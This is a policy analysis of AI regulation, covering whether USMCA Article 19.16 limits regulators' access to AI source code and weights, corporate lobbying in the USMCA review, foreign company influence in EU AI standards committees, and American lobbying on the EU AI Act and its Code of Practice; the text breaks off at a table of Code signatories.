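No USMCA dispute panel appears to have interpreted Article 19.16, so the assessments below rest on its wording.

| What the regulator wants | Does Article 19.16 reach it? | What lawyers could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| To read a safety report | Almost certainly not | Whether a detailed description gives access to an algorithm |
| To run tests through an interface | No | Very little |
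| To inspect model weights | Probably not | Whether weights count as an algorithm |
| To see training code before release | Quite possibly | Whether the code belongs to the product on sale, and whether the exception applies |

A safety report describes what a developer tested, what it found and what precautions it took, and a regulator can read it without seeing any code. The only difficulty is the definition of an algorithm, since a very detailed account of a training method could set out "a defined sequence of steps". But the article protects an algorithm from disclosure only when it is expressed in source code, and an ordinary summary of a method is nowhere near that detailed. Most of the transparency duties proposed for frontier models should therefore be compatible with the article, unless officials ask for something close to the code itself.

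Testing a model through an interface is even less likely to conflict with Article 19.16, because the regulator's staff never see the software. They send prompts to the model and study its answers, as customers do, perhaps with the safety filters turned off. A developer could object to the cost or the security risk, but it would need a different legal ground.

Model weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. The chapter never mentions them. A lawyer for a developer could argue that a model and its weights together carry out a defined sequence of calculations to obtain a result, which fits the definition of an algorithm. The weak point is again that the source code must express the algorithm, and developers store the weights separately from the source code. If a panel accepted the argument anyway, a regulator could still inspect the weights in a specific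 investigation or examination.

A rule that no model may go on sale until officials have seen its training code comes closest to what the article forbids, because training code is source code. The article bans governments from requiring access to software's source code as a condition for selling that software or a product containing it. A government could argue that a developer sells access to a finished model, and that the code used to train it may not be part of that product. The developer would reply that the two are inseparable, since nobody could make the model without the code.

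The government could also invoke the exception. An official who reviews one named model before its release is arguably carrying out "a specific ... examination", and the text does not require any suspicion of wrongdoing. The developer would answer that a demand made of every model is a general licensing condition, which the word "specific" is meant to exclude. Both readings are reasonable. A regulator could reduce the legal risk by demanding code only for models that had failed an earlier test, or by allowing release while the review continued.

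A demand for code may not be a "condition" of sale if a company that refuses is fined but may keep selling. That distinction would be hard to defend if the fine were large enough.

### What associations asked for in the USMCA review

The USMCA requires its members to review it after six years. For the review, USTR received 1,514 comments and heard nearly 150 witnesses (Greer, *Opening Statement for House Ways and Means and Senate Finance Committees*, 2025). Public Citizen read the technology industry's submissions and reported that CCIA wanted to bar governments from "requesting information on AI model weights" as a condition for market access (*Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review*, 2025).

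CCIA (2025) urged USTR to leave USMCA's digital chapter unchanged, but suggested an AI annex if negotiators decided to add to the agreement. Under the annex, the three governments would promise not to make companies disclose model weights before marketing an AI product. A regulator could still ask how the weights work, or demand them after launch. CCIA did not say whether "disclosure" includes confidential handovers to officials as well as publication, or include an exception for specific investigations like the one in Article 19.16. Read strictly, the annex could stop a regulator from inspecting weights before release, even under secure conditions. The current text probably allows such inspections.

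Other parts of the annex could matter as much. CCIA wanted the governments to avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds" based on users or computing power that disadvantage specific suppliers, and to distinguish developers' duties from deployers'. It had asked South Korea for much the same a few weeks earlier. If a trade agreement included these provisions, they would apply to future laws in three countries. CCIA also wanted the members to confirm that the core rules of the digital chapter apply to AI systems, which could strengthen the argument that Article 19.16 already covers parts of a model besides its code.

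In its *Comments on the Operation of the USMCA* (2025), BSA asked that the agreement "continue to prohibit" forced disclosure of technology "such as source code, algorithms, or other trade secrets". BSA did not mention weights, and the agreement's source-code clause, Article 19.16, does not cover other trade secrets. BSA may have been thinking of the investment chapter, which separately limits demands that investors transfer technology. But if negotiators adopted BSA's summary as new treaty language, they would extend the source-code clause considerably, very likely to weights, which most leading developers keep secret.

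The Consumer Technology Association wanted the digital chapter left unchanged, according to Greer. Public Citizen is generally right that industry groups pressed for constraints on AI regulation, but the request about weights came from CCIA. Public Citizen's list of nine groups may also overstate the number of separate organizations, because it includes both BSA and the Global Data Alliance, which BSA describes as its sister initiative.

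### Theft, forced transfer and the critics' reply

Companies say they need source-code clauses because a government could use a safety review to obtain technology and pass it to local competitors. USTR's *The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Fact Sheet* describes the agreement's source-code article as protection against forced disclosure, and ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) gives the same reason. Officials can also lose secrets by accident. This argument is stronger for model weights than for most software, because anyone with a copy of a frontier model's weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If ten governments each held a copy, thieves would have ten more targets, which ought to worry safety regulators too.

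Critics reply that the clause goes further than the risk of theft requires. The exception for specific cases shows that governments can get access while protecting secrecy, and they could do the same in routine reviews. Public Citizen adds that access to weights can be essential for independent audits, for finding security flaws and for detecting dangerous behaviour before it causes harm. Regulators can learn a good deal from tests through an interface, but a developer controls what the interface exposes. Officials could reduce the risk of theft by examining the weights on the developer's premises and keeping no copy. Article 19.16 would not let a government do this routinely with source code, because it bars governments from requiring access as well as transfer.

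There is less evidence that the clause has stopped a rule. The Democratic congresswoman Jayapal (2025) argued that it undermines AI regulation and "right-to-repair" laws, which help owners fix their own equipment. Yet she noted that six US states had begun adopting such laws since the clause took effect. *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab*, in the Canadian policy magazine Monitor, says only that the clause "could impede" AI regulation. Legislators may have dropped proposals because of unpublished legal advice, but the critics' main examples are of effects the clause might have.

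Industry's reassurances understate the limits that USMCA places on regulators. In *Hearing Testimony regarding the USMCA Six-Year Review*, BSA's representative, Whitlock (2025), told USTR that nothing in the agreement restricts Congress from enacting new AI rules, citing its public policy exceptions. Whitlock was mainly defending the articles on data transfers, where the argument from those exceptions is stronger. A law requiring every developer to hand over training code before release could conflict with Article 19.16 when applied to a Canadian company.

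### The Warren letter and the state of the review

In a letter dated 22 July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jan Schakowsky, both Democrats, urged the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, to remove source-code secrecy provisions from any revised USMCA (Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026). They asked whether officials had discussed these provisions with technology executives, and whether the administration had promised them in return for donations to Trump's causes. They also asked the administration to commit to signing no trade agreement that overrides federal, state or local power to regulate AI. They requested answers by 5 August. It is unclear whether Greer replied.

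The letter somewhat overstates both the law and the lobbying. It says the USMCA keeps governments from requiring source code "outside of open investigations", but the exception also covers inspections and examinations. It cites Public Citizen for the claim that lobbyists wanted to bar governments from requesting information on how model weights operate, so it does not independently confirm that claim. It also leaves out CCIA's condition that the ban would apply to marketing.

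The United States had already declined to renew the USMCA at the joint review on 1 July, according to Greer's statement in WTAQ's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026). The agreement stays in force until 2036 unless the members extend it, according to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026), so Article 19.16 still applies. The members now face yearly reviews.

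The American government has given little sign of adopting CCIA's annex. The issues Greer listed for Congress in December 2025 included Canada's laws on streaming and online news but not source code or AI, though he said the list was not exhaustive. ICPA, a group of trade-compliance professionals, found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in published government texts. Its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* names a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible change.

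In August Greer said that a coming deal with Canada would include "digital trade alignment", which could mean many things. The talks ended on 21 August, and the law professor Barry Appleton writes in *They Already Had Almost Everything* (2026) that the dispute near the end was over Canadian content on streaming services. By November the United States was charging a 50% tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza 2026).

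### How EU agreements differ

The EU's 2020 trade agreement with the United Kingdom also forbids either side to require access to source code owned by the other side's companies. This ban is wider than the USMCA's in that it applies whether or not access is a condition of sale, so a regulator could not avoid it by replacing a sales ban with a fine. However, unlike the USMCA's, it does not mention algorithms.

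The exceptions differ more. The EU-UK agreement lets courts and competition authorities require source code. It also lets a regulator do so under laws that protect "public safety with regard to users online", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. That exception does not depend on a specific investigation, so it could support routine demands for training code. But "users online" may not cover every risk from AI. A chatbot that encourages self-harm endangers its users, while a model that helps somebody attack a power grid mostly endangers other people. In the second case, a government would probably need the agreement's general or security exceptions.

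In May 2026, the European Parliament passed a resolution on AI and trade that called for digital trade agreements to "preserve the technical access needed by regulators" to enforce the AI Act, which gives the Commission powers to evaluate general-purpose models. The resolution also called for civil society groups and independent researchers to have access to source code and algorithms. This second demand goes well beyond the exceptions in either agreement, and companies worried about theft would oppose it strongly. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade agreements and does not have to follow the resolution, but it needs the Parliament's consent before most of them can take effect.

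## How do foreign companies shape AI rules through standards bodies?

Foreign companies help write Europe's AI standards mainly through their European offices. A company with a branch in France, for example, can join the French standards body, which sends experts to the European committee drafting standards for the AI Act. American companies, especially Microsoft and IBM, seem to have used this route more than Chinese ones. Company employees also edit many of the international standards that the committee considers adopting. In the best-documented dispute, however, the European Commission rejected an international standard that large American companies had favoured.

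### Why a standard can matter as much as the law

The AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. Their providers must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight, but the Act sets out these requirements in general terms. For instance, the risk that remains after a provider's precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Harmonised standards are meant to supply such details.

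According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. For example, if a regulator suspects that the maker of a recruitment tool has poor quality controls, the regulator has to show that they fall short if the company followed the standard, whereas a company that used its own methods has to convince the regulator that they satisfy the Act. The standards are voluntary, but few companies are likely to give up that protection.

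The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. According to the Digital Policy Alert database, the Commission did this for the first standard written for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, on 14 October 2026, three months after the standard was adopted.

### How the European committee works

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up the committee JTC 21 in June 2021. A standard passes through five stages, and a foreign company can try to influence each one.

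| Stage | Who decides | What a foreign company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a standard | European Commission | Lobby the Commission |
| Drafting | Experts in working groups | Send employees or consultants as experts |
| Public enquiry | Working groups, after national bodies collect comments | Comment through a national body |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | Join the national committees that settle each country's position |
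| Assessment and publication of the reference | European Commission | Lobby the Commission |

Experts must apply to join JTC 21 through a national body, which usually charges a membership fee. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. A multinational with offices in ten countries can therefore take part in ten national discussions, while a small German firm can take part in one. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that large companies also pay consultants to sit on national committees in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants do not have to name their clients.

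In the working groups, experts speak for themselves and their employers, but participants hear only a speaker's name and country, so one company's view can look like agreement among several countries. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make similar points and then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Dornier described a milder case in which an expert defended a comment by a company colleague in another country's delegation.

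National delegations cast the votes. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three of them, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). This does not give Microsoft three votes, because a head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed. But heads of delegation usually have more time for the work than other members, and their opinions influence the committee's decisions.

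### How many seats do foreign companies hold?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Commission officials can see one, but it shows only which national body appointed each expert, so a Huawei employee appointed by the French body would appear as a French expert.

Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee in their profiles, and added some whom others had named in posts or conference programmes. It found 143 people.

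| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others (the remainder) | 29 | 20% |

The group's main finding was that corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the committee, but most of the corporate employees worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter of the 54 corporate employees (13 or 14 people) worked for American corporations, and four worked for Huawei, the only Chinese company found. Foreign companies employed roughly one in eight of the people on the list, not counting any consultants they paid. Their employees were more concentrated, with four each at Microsoft and IBM, while most European companies had one person on the committee.

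The list is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. The count may overstate the share of consultants, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership online. Consultants can win clients by advertising a seat on the committee, while civil servants gain little from doing so.

In a later count, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The count was based on a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025. The European Commission reported the result in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A year earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority.

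The two counts may differ largely because they classify consultants differently. If as few as seven of the 24 consultants on the LinkedIn list had called themselves independent, the non-industry share there would also have exceeded half. The Commission did not say how many people answered the questionnaire, and the full results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check this.

Neither count measures who does the work. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the drafts and at most five write them. A few well-prepared experts could therefore have more influence than a much larger group that rarely attends.

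### How an international text becomes a European standard

ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, have a joint AI committee called SC 42. It has 48 participating members, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The members are national bodies, so American and Chinese companies can take part through their home countries without needing a European branch.

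Under agreements between the European and international organisations, a European standard can refer to an international one or adopt it in full. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones. JTC 21's terms of reference, as given in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, require it to consider SC 42's texts. In autumn 2024, more than a third of the standards it was developing were highly similar to international ones, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Seven of the international texts had a named editor, and six of those editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM.

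The most important dispute over adoption was about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies pushed JTC 21 to use it as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also the European editor for the subject.

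The European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because it deals with risks to the organisation that uses it, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the international standard's definition of risk, a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against its own profits. The European standards committee JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and rewrite the rest, which produced EN 18286.

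American companies failed to get the earlier standard adopted in full, but much of its wording may have survived. Both standards are now published, so a researcher could check by comparing them clause by clause. The Commission stopped a text that conflicted with the law before the committee had finished drafting it, but officials would find it harder to notice a weak test that is legally compliant.

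According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that large companies wanted the delay, but they offered no direct evidence, and a real disagreement about the law could have taken just as long. The EU later gave the late standards as one reason for easing the AI Act's timetable, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the act's high-risk duties. Companies that wanted more time benefited from the postponement, whether or not they had caused the delay.

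Other standards are still unfinished. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of already active experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They wanted the main standards ready by the end of 2026, but the draft on logging, which covers the records an AI system keeps of its own operation, went to public enquiry only in May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a publication date of May 2027. Relying on these experts saves time, but it also favours organisations that had the resources to take part from the start.

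### Have Chinese companies changed the text?

Chinese companies, mainly Huawei, hold some prominent positions in AI standards work. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its study in January 2025, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Japan's Fujitsu and America's NVIDIA led some of its working groups. In Europe, the study found four current and two former Huawei employees on JTC 21. Huawei also had people on the French and British national AI committees.

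The European Commission left out ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, when it chose who should write the standards, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. Giving the work to CEN and CENELEC instead did not keep either group out.

This evidence does not show that Chinese companies changed a standard. A chair has some influence through setting agendas and judging when members agree, but other members would probably object to a chair who openly favoured an employer. Corporate Europe Observatory counted seats, not proposals or adopted clauses. It did not name the employers of three of the six corporate editors, so someone from a Chinese company may have edited one of the texts.

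Counting proposals would not reliably measure influence either, because a company can split one idea into ten proposals, and a committee may accept the corrections to wording and reject everything of substance. As with consultation submissions, researchers would have to check each proposal against the published text, and they could then compare the success rates of Chinese, American and European companies. Outsiders cannot do this for JTC 21, because CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations.

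Even when a standards body accepts a company's proposal, the proposal may have little to do with the company's nationality. Multinational companies have staff who work across borders, and Huawei and Microsoft may both want one international standard with few strict requirements. Claims that China or the United States is "winning" AI standards need evidence about particular clauses.

### The case for company experts, and against

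The Commission defends industry's role mainly by arguing that translating legal duties into tests takes technical knowledge. Its checklist for assessing a standard covers whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others can reproduce the tests. People who build AI systems are well placed to judge whether a proposed test would work, and companies are the main users of the finished standards. The Commission adds that if it applied the conflict-of-interest rules of its own expert groups, AI providers could not take part.

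That is a good reason not to exclude companies, but a weaker one for keeping their role secret. Corporate Europe Observatory also asked the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients, neither of which would exclude anyone. The Commission replied that draft standards are not part of EU law until it publishes the reference, and that disclosing the papers behind them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. These arguments explain its refusal to release minutes better than its reluctance to have the experts' employers named.

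Critics also object to private bodies drafting public duties. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, academics cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, say the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. A committee that decides how much bias is acceptable in a hiring tool makes a political choice as well as a technical one. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, acknowledged that standards tend to prescribe a process rather than an outcome, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A company could follow every step for reducing bias and still sell a biased system.

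Civil society has few representatives on the committees that write AI standards. It supplied only two of the 89 members of the British national AI committee and about 4% of the French committee. Four EU-funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in JTC 21, but they have no vote. Their average annual grants come to about €4.2 million for standards of every kind, which Corporate Europe Observatory says is often not enough.

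They still have some influence. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management and quality management standards, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group. The Commission has also said that civil society participates more in this work than in other product-safety standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission properly reviews the substance of the standards. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for more openness. Both are private organisations and can decline, though the Commission pays for some of their work.

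### Are there standards for frontier models?

The EU has no harmonised standard for the safety of frontier models, and the standards JTC 21 is drafting cover only high-risk systems. But Article 40 of the AI Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products.

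For now, the EU relies on a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, which makers of general-purpose models can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts, many of them academics, led the drafting and met with model developers in dedicated workshops. Signing the code does not give a company the presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards.

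Much of the detail that a standards committee would normally supply is still missing, and the European Commission has begun to publish work that fills it in. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of the code's commitments, on who inside a company is responsible for severe risks. The code requires developers to assign four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the arrangements work. The report provides a checklist for developers based on the code's wording, EU law and practice in other safety-critical industries.

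A foreign developer that wants to influence Europe's frontier-safety rules therefore has more reason to approach the Commission than to join JTC 21. That could change if the Commission requests a standard. The drafters would probably start from the code, much as JTC 21 worked through ISO/IEC 42001, and would need experts who have trained and tested frontier models. Most of those people work for the companies the standard would cover.

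## Did American companies change the EU's AI Act?

American companies got much of what they asked for in the AI Act and the rules that followed it, but on most points European governments or companies wanted the same thing. The clearest sign of the American companies' own influence is that the drafters of the Code of Practice made discrimination an optional risk after Google and Microsoft had asked for this in identical words. The evidence of their influence is weaker for the duties on general-purpose models that the EU agreed in 2023, and weaker still for the 2026 delay to the rules on high-risk systems. The companies also lost some big arguments. The Act regulates the developers of large models, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them.

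### Who should answer for a general-purpose model?

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI by what people use it for. Software that screens job applicants counted as high-risk and needed a conformity assessment, while a spam filter had almost no obligations. A large language model doesn't fit that scheme, since a customer could build either product on it. The Commission left such models out. It saw no need even to define them, "as only high-risk use is regulated", according to Council minutes quoted in Schyns's *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory.

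National governments brought general-purpose AI into the negotiations. A Council draft mentioned it in November 2021, and in 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed duties for its developers. These were lighter than the requirements for high-risk systems, and developers would have checked their own compliance. Some governments welcomed the idea, and others wanted the Act to exclude general-purpose AI.

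American companies made most general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and they wanted the duties to fall on deployers, such as a company that turned a model into hiring software. Google told the Commission that the French plan "completely shifts the burden to GPAI providers". In a July 2022 paper, it added that some of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. Microsoft wrote to the next Council presidency, held by the Czech Republic, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI.

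OpenAI made a similar case. Three of its staff met Commission officials in June 2022, and in September the company sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper. Perrigo (2023) obtained the paper through a freedom-of-information request and reported on it in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT. Three of OpenAI's requests can be compared with the position that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023.

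| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Not high-risk by default; separate, lighter duties |
| Drop an amendment that made systems high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work | Dropped |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions | Exemption for systems with no material effect on a decision |

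"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights told Perrigo. That is true of these three points, but it doesn't show that OpenAI caused the changes. Google and Microsoft were making the same main argument with far more staff, and OpenAI said it had written at policymakers' request. The Commission had also started from the idea that the law should regulate uses, before any government proposed duties for general-purpose models. This is evidence against the companies' influence but doesn't rule it out, because technology companies had also lobbied the Commission while it was writing that first draft.

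### What did ChatGPT change?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, just before the Council settled its position. The member governments agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details. In March 2023 the two MEPs in charge of the file, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, went further and proposed classing systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk.

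Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 67 meetings on AI that MEPs reported in March 2023, the most in any month of that year. MEPs reported 277 such meetings between January and early October, 185 of them with industry and its associations. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI, 84 of them with industry. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, and then withdrew the threat.

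By June, MEPs had dropped the high-risk label and created a category of "foundation models". Developers of these models would have had to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. OpenAI supported the new category, but civil society groups found it too narrow.

The March text might well have failed in Parliament without company lobbying, although the order of events fits the campaigners' view that lobbying caused the retreat. The text was only a proposal by two members, and its obvious weakness was that it would have put a chatbot that writes birthday poems under the same rules as software that marks exams. Axel Voss, a German conservative MEP, objected to this at once.

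### Why France and Germany defended their own developers

In the second half of 2023, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final law in private. American companies sent national governments precise amendments. Meta's amendments filled 134 pages, laid out in four columns like the negotiators' own working document, with "Meta's suggestion" where the agreed text would go. The US government sent its own edits in August. One would have let the experts who check foundation models be "sufficiently" rather than fully independent.

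The companies disagreed about a special tier that negotiators considered in October for the most capable models. In a paper dated 13 October, four days before the plan became public, Microsoft asked that the Act regulate only that tier. Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier.

By then France had turned against the kind of duties it had proposed in 2022. Mistral, a French developer, had started up in May 2023 and raised €105 million within four weeks. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of Mistral's founding advisers, wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped to organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs and liability. Germany, whose own developer Aleph Alpha had just raised $500 million, moved towards the French position.

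In November Germany, France and Italy agreed a joint paper, which Reuters obtained. According to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards describing what a model can do and its limits, and would at first face no penalties for breaking the code. The governments also held that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology, much as Microsoft and OpenAI had told officials. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue.

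American lobbying does not easily explain the French reversal, since Google and Microsoft had made the same argument in 2022, when France was proposing the duties. Mistral is the more obvious new factor, though ChatGPT had also changed how governments saw the market. The European developers had some ties to the American industry. Mistral's founders had worked for Google and Meta, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was a major investor. But a young French company has its own reasons to avoid compliance costs. Corporate Europe Observatory itself wrote at the time that the governments were acting under pressure from Big Tech "and their own industry".

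### What the final Act kept

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The Act puts duties on developers of all general-purpose models and adds more for the most powerful ones. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of these models have to assess and reduce such risks.

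| Issue | What American companies wanted | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main responsibility | Google, Microsoft and OpenAI: deployers | Developers have duties of their own |
| High-risk by default | No | No |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | Microsoft: only for these. Google: no such tier | Yes, alongside basic duties for other models |
| Copyrighted training data | Google, Microsoft and Meta: no disclosure duty | Developers publish a summary of training data |
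| Outside experts | Microsoft: remove them | Developers may test their own models |
| Models not on the market | Microsoft: exempt them | Exempt while in research and testing |

The final law was a defeat for the companies compared with the Commission's 2021 proposal, which placed no requirements on these developers, but a success compared with the two MEPs' proposal of March 2023. A preference-attainment score would therefore change sign depending on which draft is used as the baseline, and neither choice is plainly wrong.

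Even where the companies got what they wanted, others may have been responsible. The Council's 2022 draft already exempted research on AI systems, so Microsoft was asking to extend an exemption that governments had accepted. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that developers that publish their models openly are also exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. That exemption benefits the French company Mistral as well as Meta.

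American companies probably helped keep general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, because they made that argument earliest and to the most officials. In the last months the French and German governments probably mattered more, since with Italy and any fourth government they could have blocked the law in the Council. But those governments didn't get their main demand, because the Act's duties are binding and carry fines. Academic work doesn't settle the matter. Padeiro (2024), in *Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act*, studied how five American companies lobbied the Council, but assumed they had influence.

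### Who got into the room for the Code of Practice

The Act did not specify how developers should assess systemic risks. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), legislators chose a Code of Practice because they had added general-purpose AI too late for the standards bodies to fill in the details in time. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to the most powerful models.

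The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to write the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment, according to Euronews (2025). Their chances to do so were very unequal. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation with LobbyControl, reported that model developers had their own workshops with the experts, and that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations attended large online meetings where they could not speak unprompted or type comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on which ones the organisers should take. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

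Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers, which was true by headcount. Giving developers separate meetings was also reasonable, because only they know how they test their models, but that doesn't explain why the other participants never received the minutes.

The consultants who helped the Commission run the process also had ties to the industry. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and the think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Campaign groups raised these ties with the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments, so a biased summary could have affected the drafts, but no one has produced an example.

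In June 2025, when the code of practice was nearly finished, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, so he was in a position to know, but he was also arguing for a stricter code.

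### How discrimination became an optional risk

The second draft of the code, from December 2024, required developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as nuclear threats or a loss of human oversight, but let them choose whether to deal with a list of additional risks. "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" was one of the systemic risks. Google and Microsoft sent EU governments confidential papers that used the same words to argue for making it optional. The drafters moved it to the optional list in the third draft, of 11 March 2025.

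This comes closer to proof of influence than anything else in the history of the Act. The request was specific, it came between two drafts, and the drafters granted it. The two companies used identical wording, so they must have worked together or copied a common source, and their requests should count as one.

However, the papers went to governments, and no one has shown that they also went to the experts who drafted the text. Those experts also had a legal reason to make the change. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models, but small, crude systems can also discriminate on a large scale. The companies argued that the draft went beyond the Act, and a careful lawyer with no stake in the matter could have agreed. Notes from the drafters' discussions would show whether they reached that view before or after they heard from the companies.

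Civil society groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president responsible for technology, that measures against violations of fundamental rights should not be voluntary. Eight current and former MEPs sent her a similar protest and, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), asked her to reject, if necessary, any code that failed to protect society from systemic risks.

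The final code kept the shorter mandatory list. Signatories always have to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also have to consider whether their model creates other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted external evaluation, but the final safety chapter still requires independent outside evaluators in many cases.

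The copyright chapter softened more. The second draft required developers to carry out due diligence on datasets they obtained from others, while the third only required them to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". American companies were again not the only ones concerned, since BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, had called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

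### The letter from the US Mission

In spring 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose adopting the code in its current form. The Mission called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to suspend the rollout of the whole Act until it had dealt with American concerns, according to a late April Bloomberg report carried by The Star as *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter, but neither side published it.

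The letter is unlikely to explain the change on discrimination, because Bloomberg's sources dated the letter to "the last few weeks", most likely after the third draft. But American officials had applied pressure earlier. In February, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that regulation could "kill" the technology, and President Trump had threatened tariffs over European fines on American companies.

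The EU did not grant the letter's main request. The Commission published the code in July 2025, later than the Act's deadline of 2 May, and the duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned. If the letter affected the code's wording, the change would appear between the third draft and the final one. In that period the safety chapter went from 16 commitments to 10, but the drafters merged some of them, so the lower number does not necessarily mean the chapter became weaker.

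### Who signed?

| Company | Decision in summer 2025 |
|---|---|
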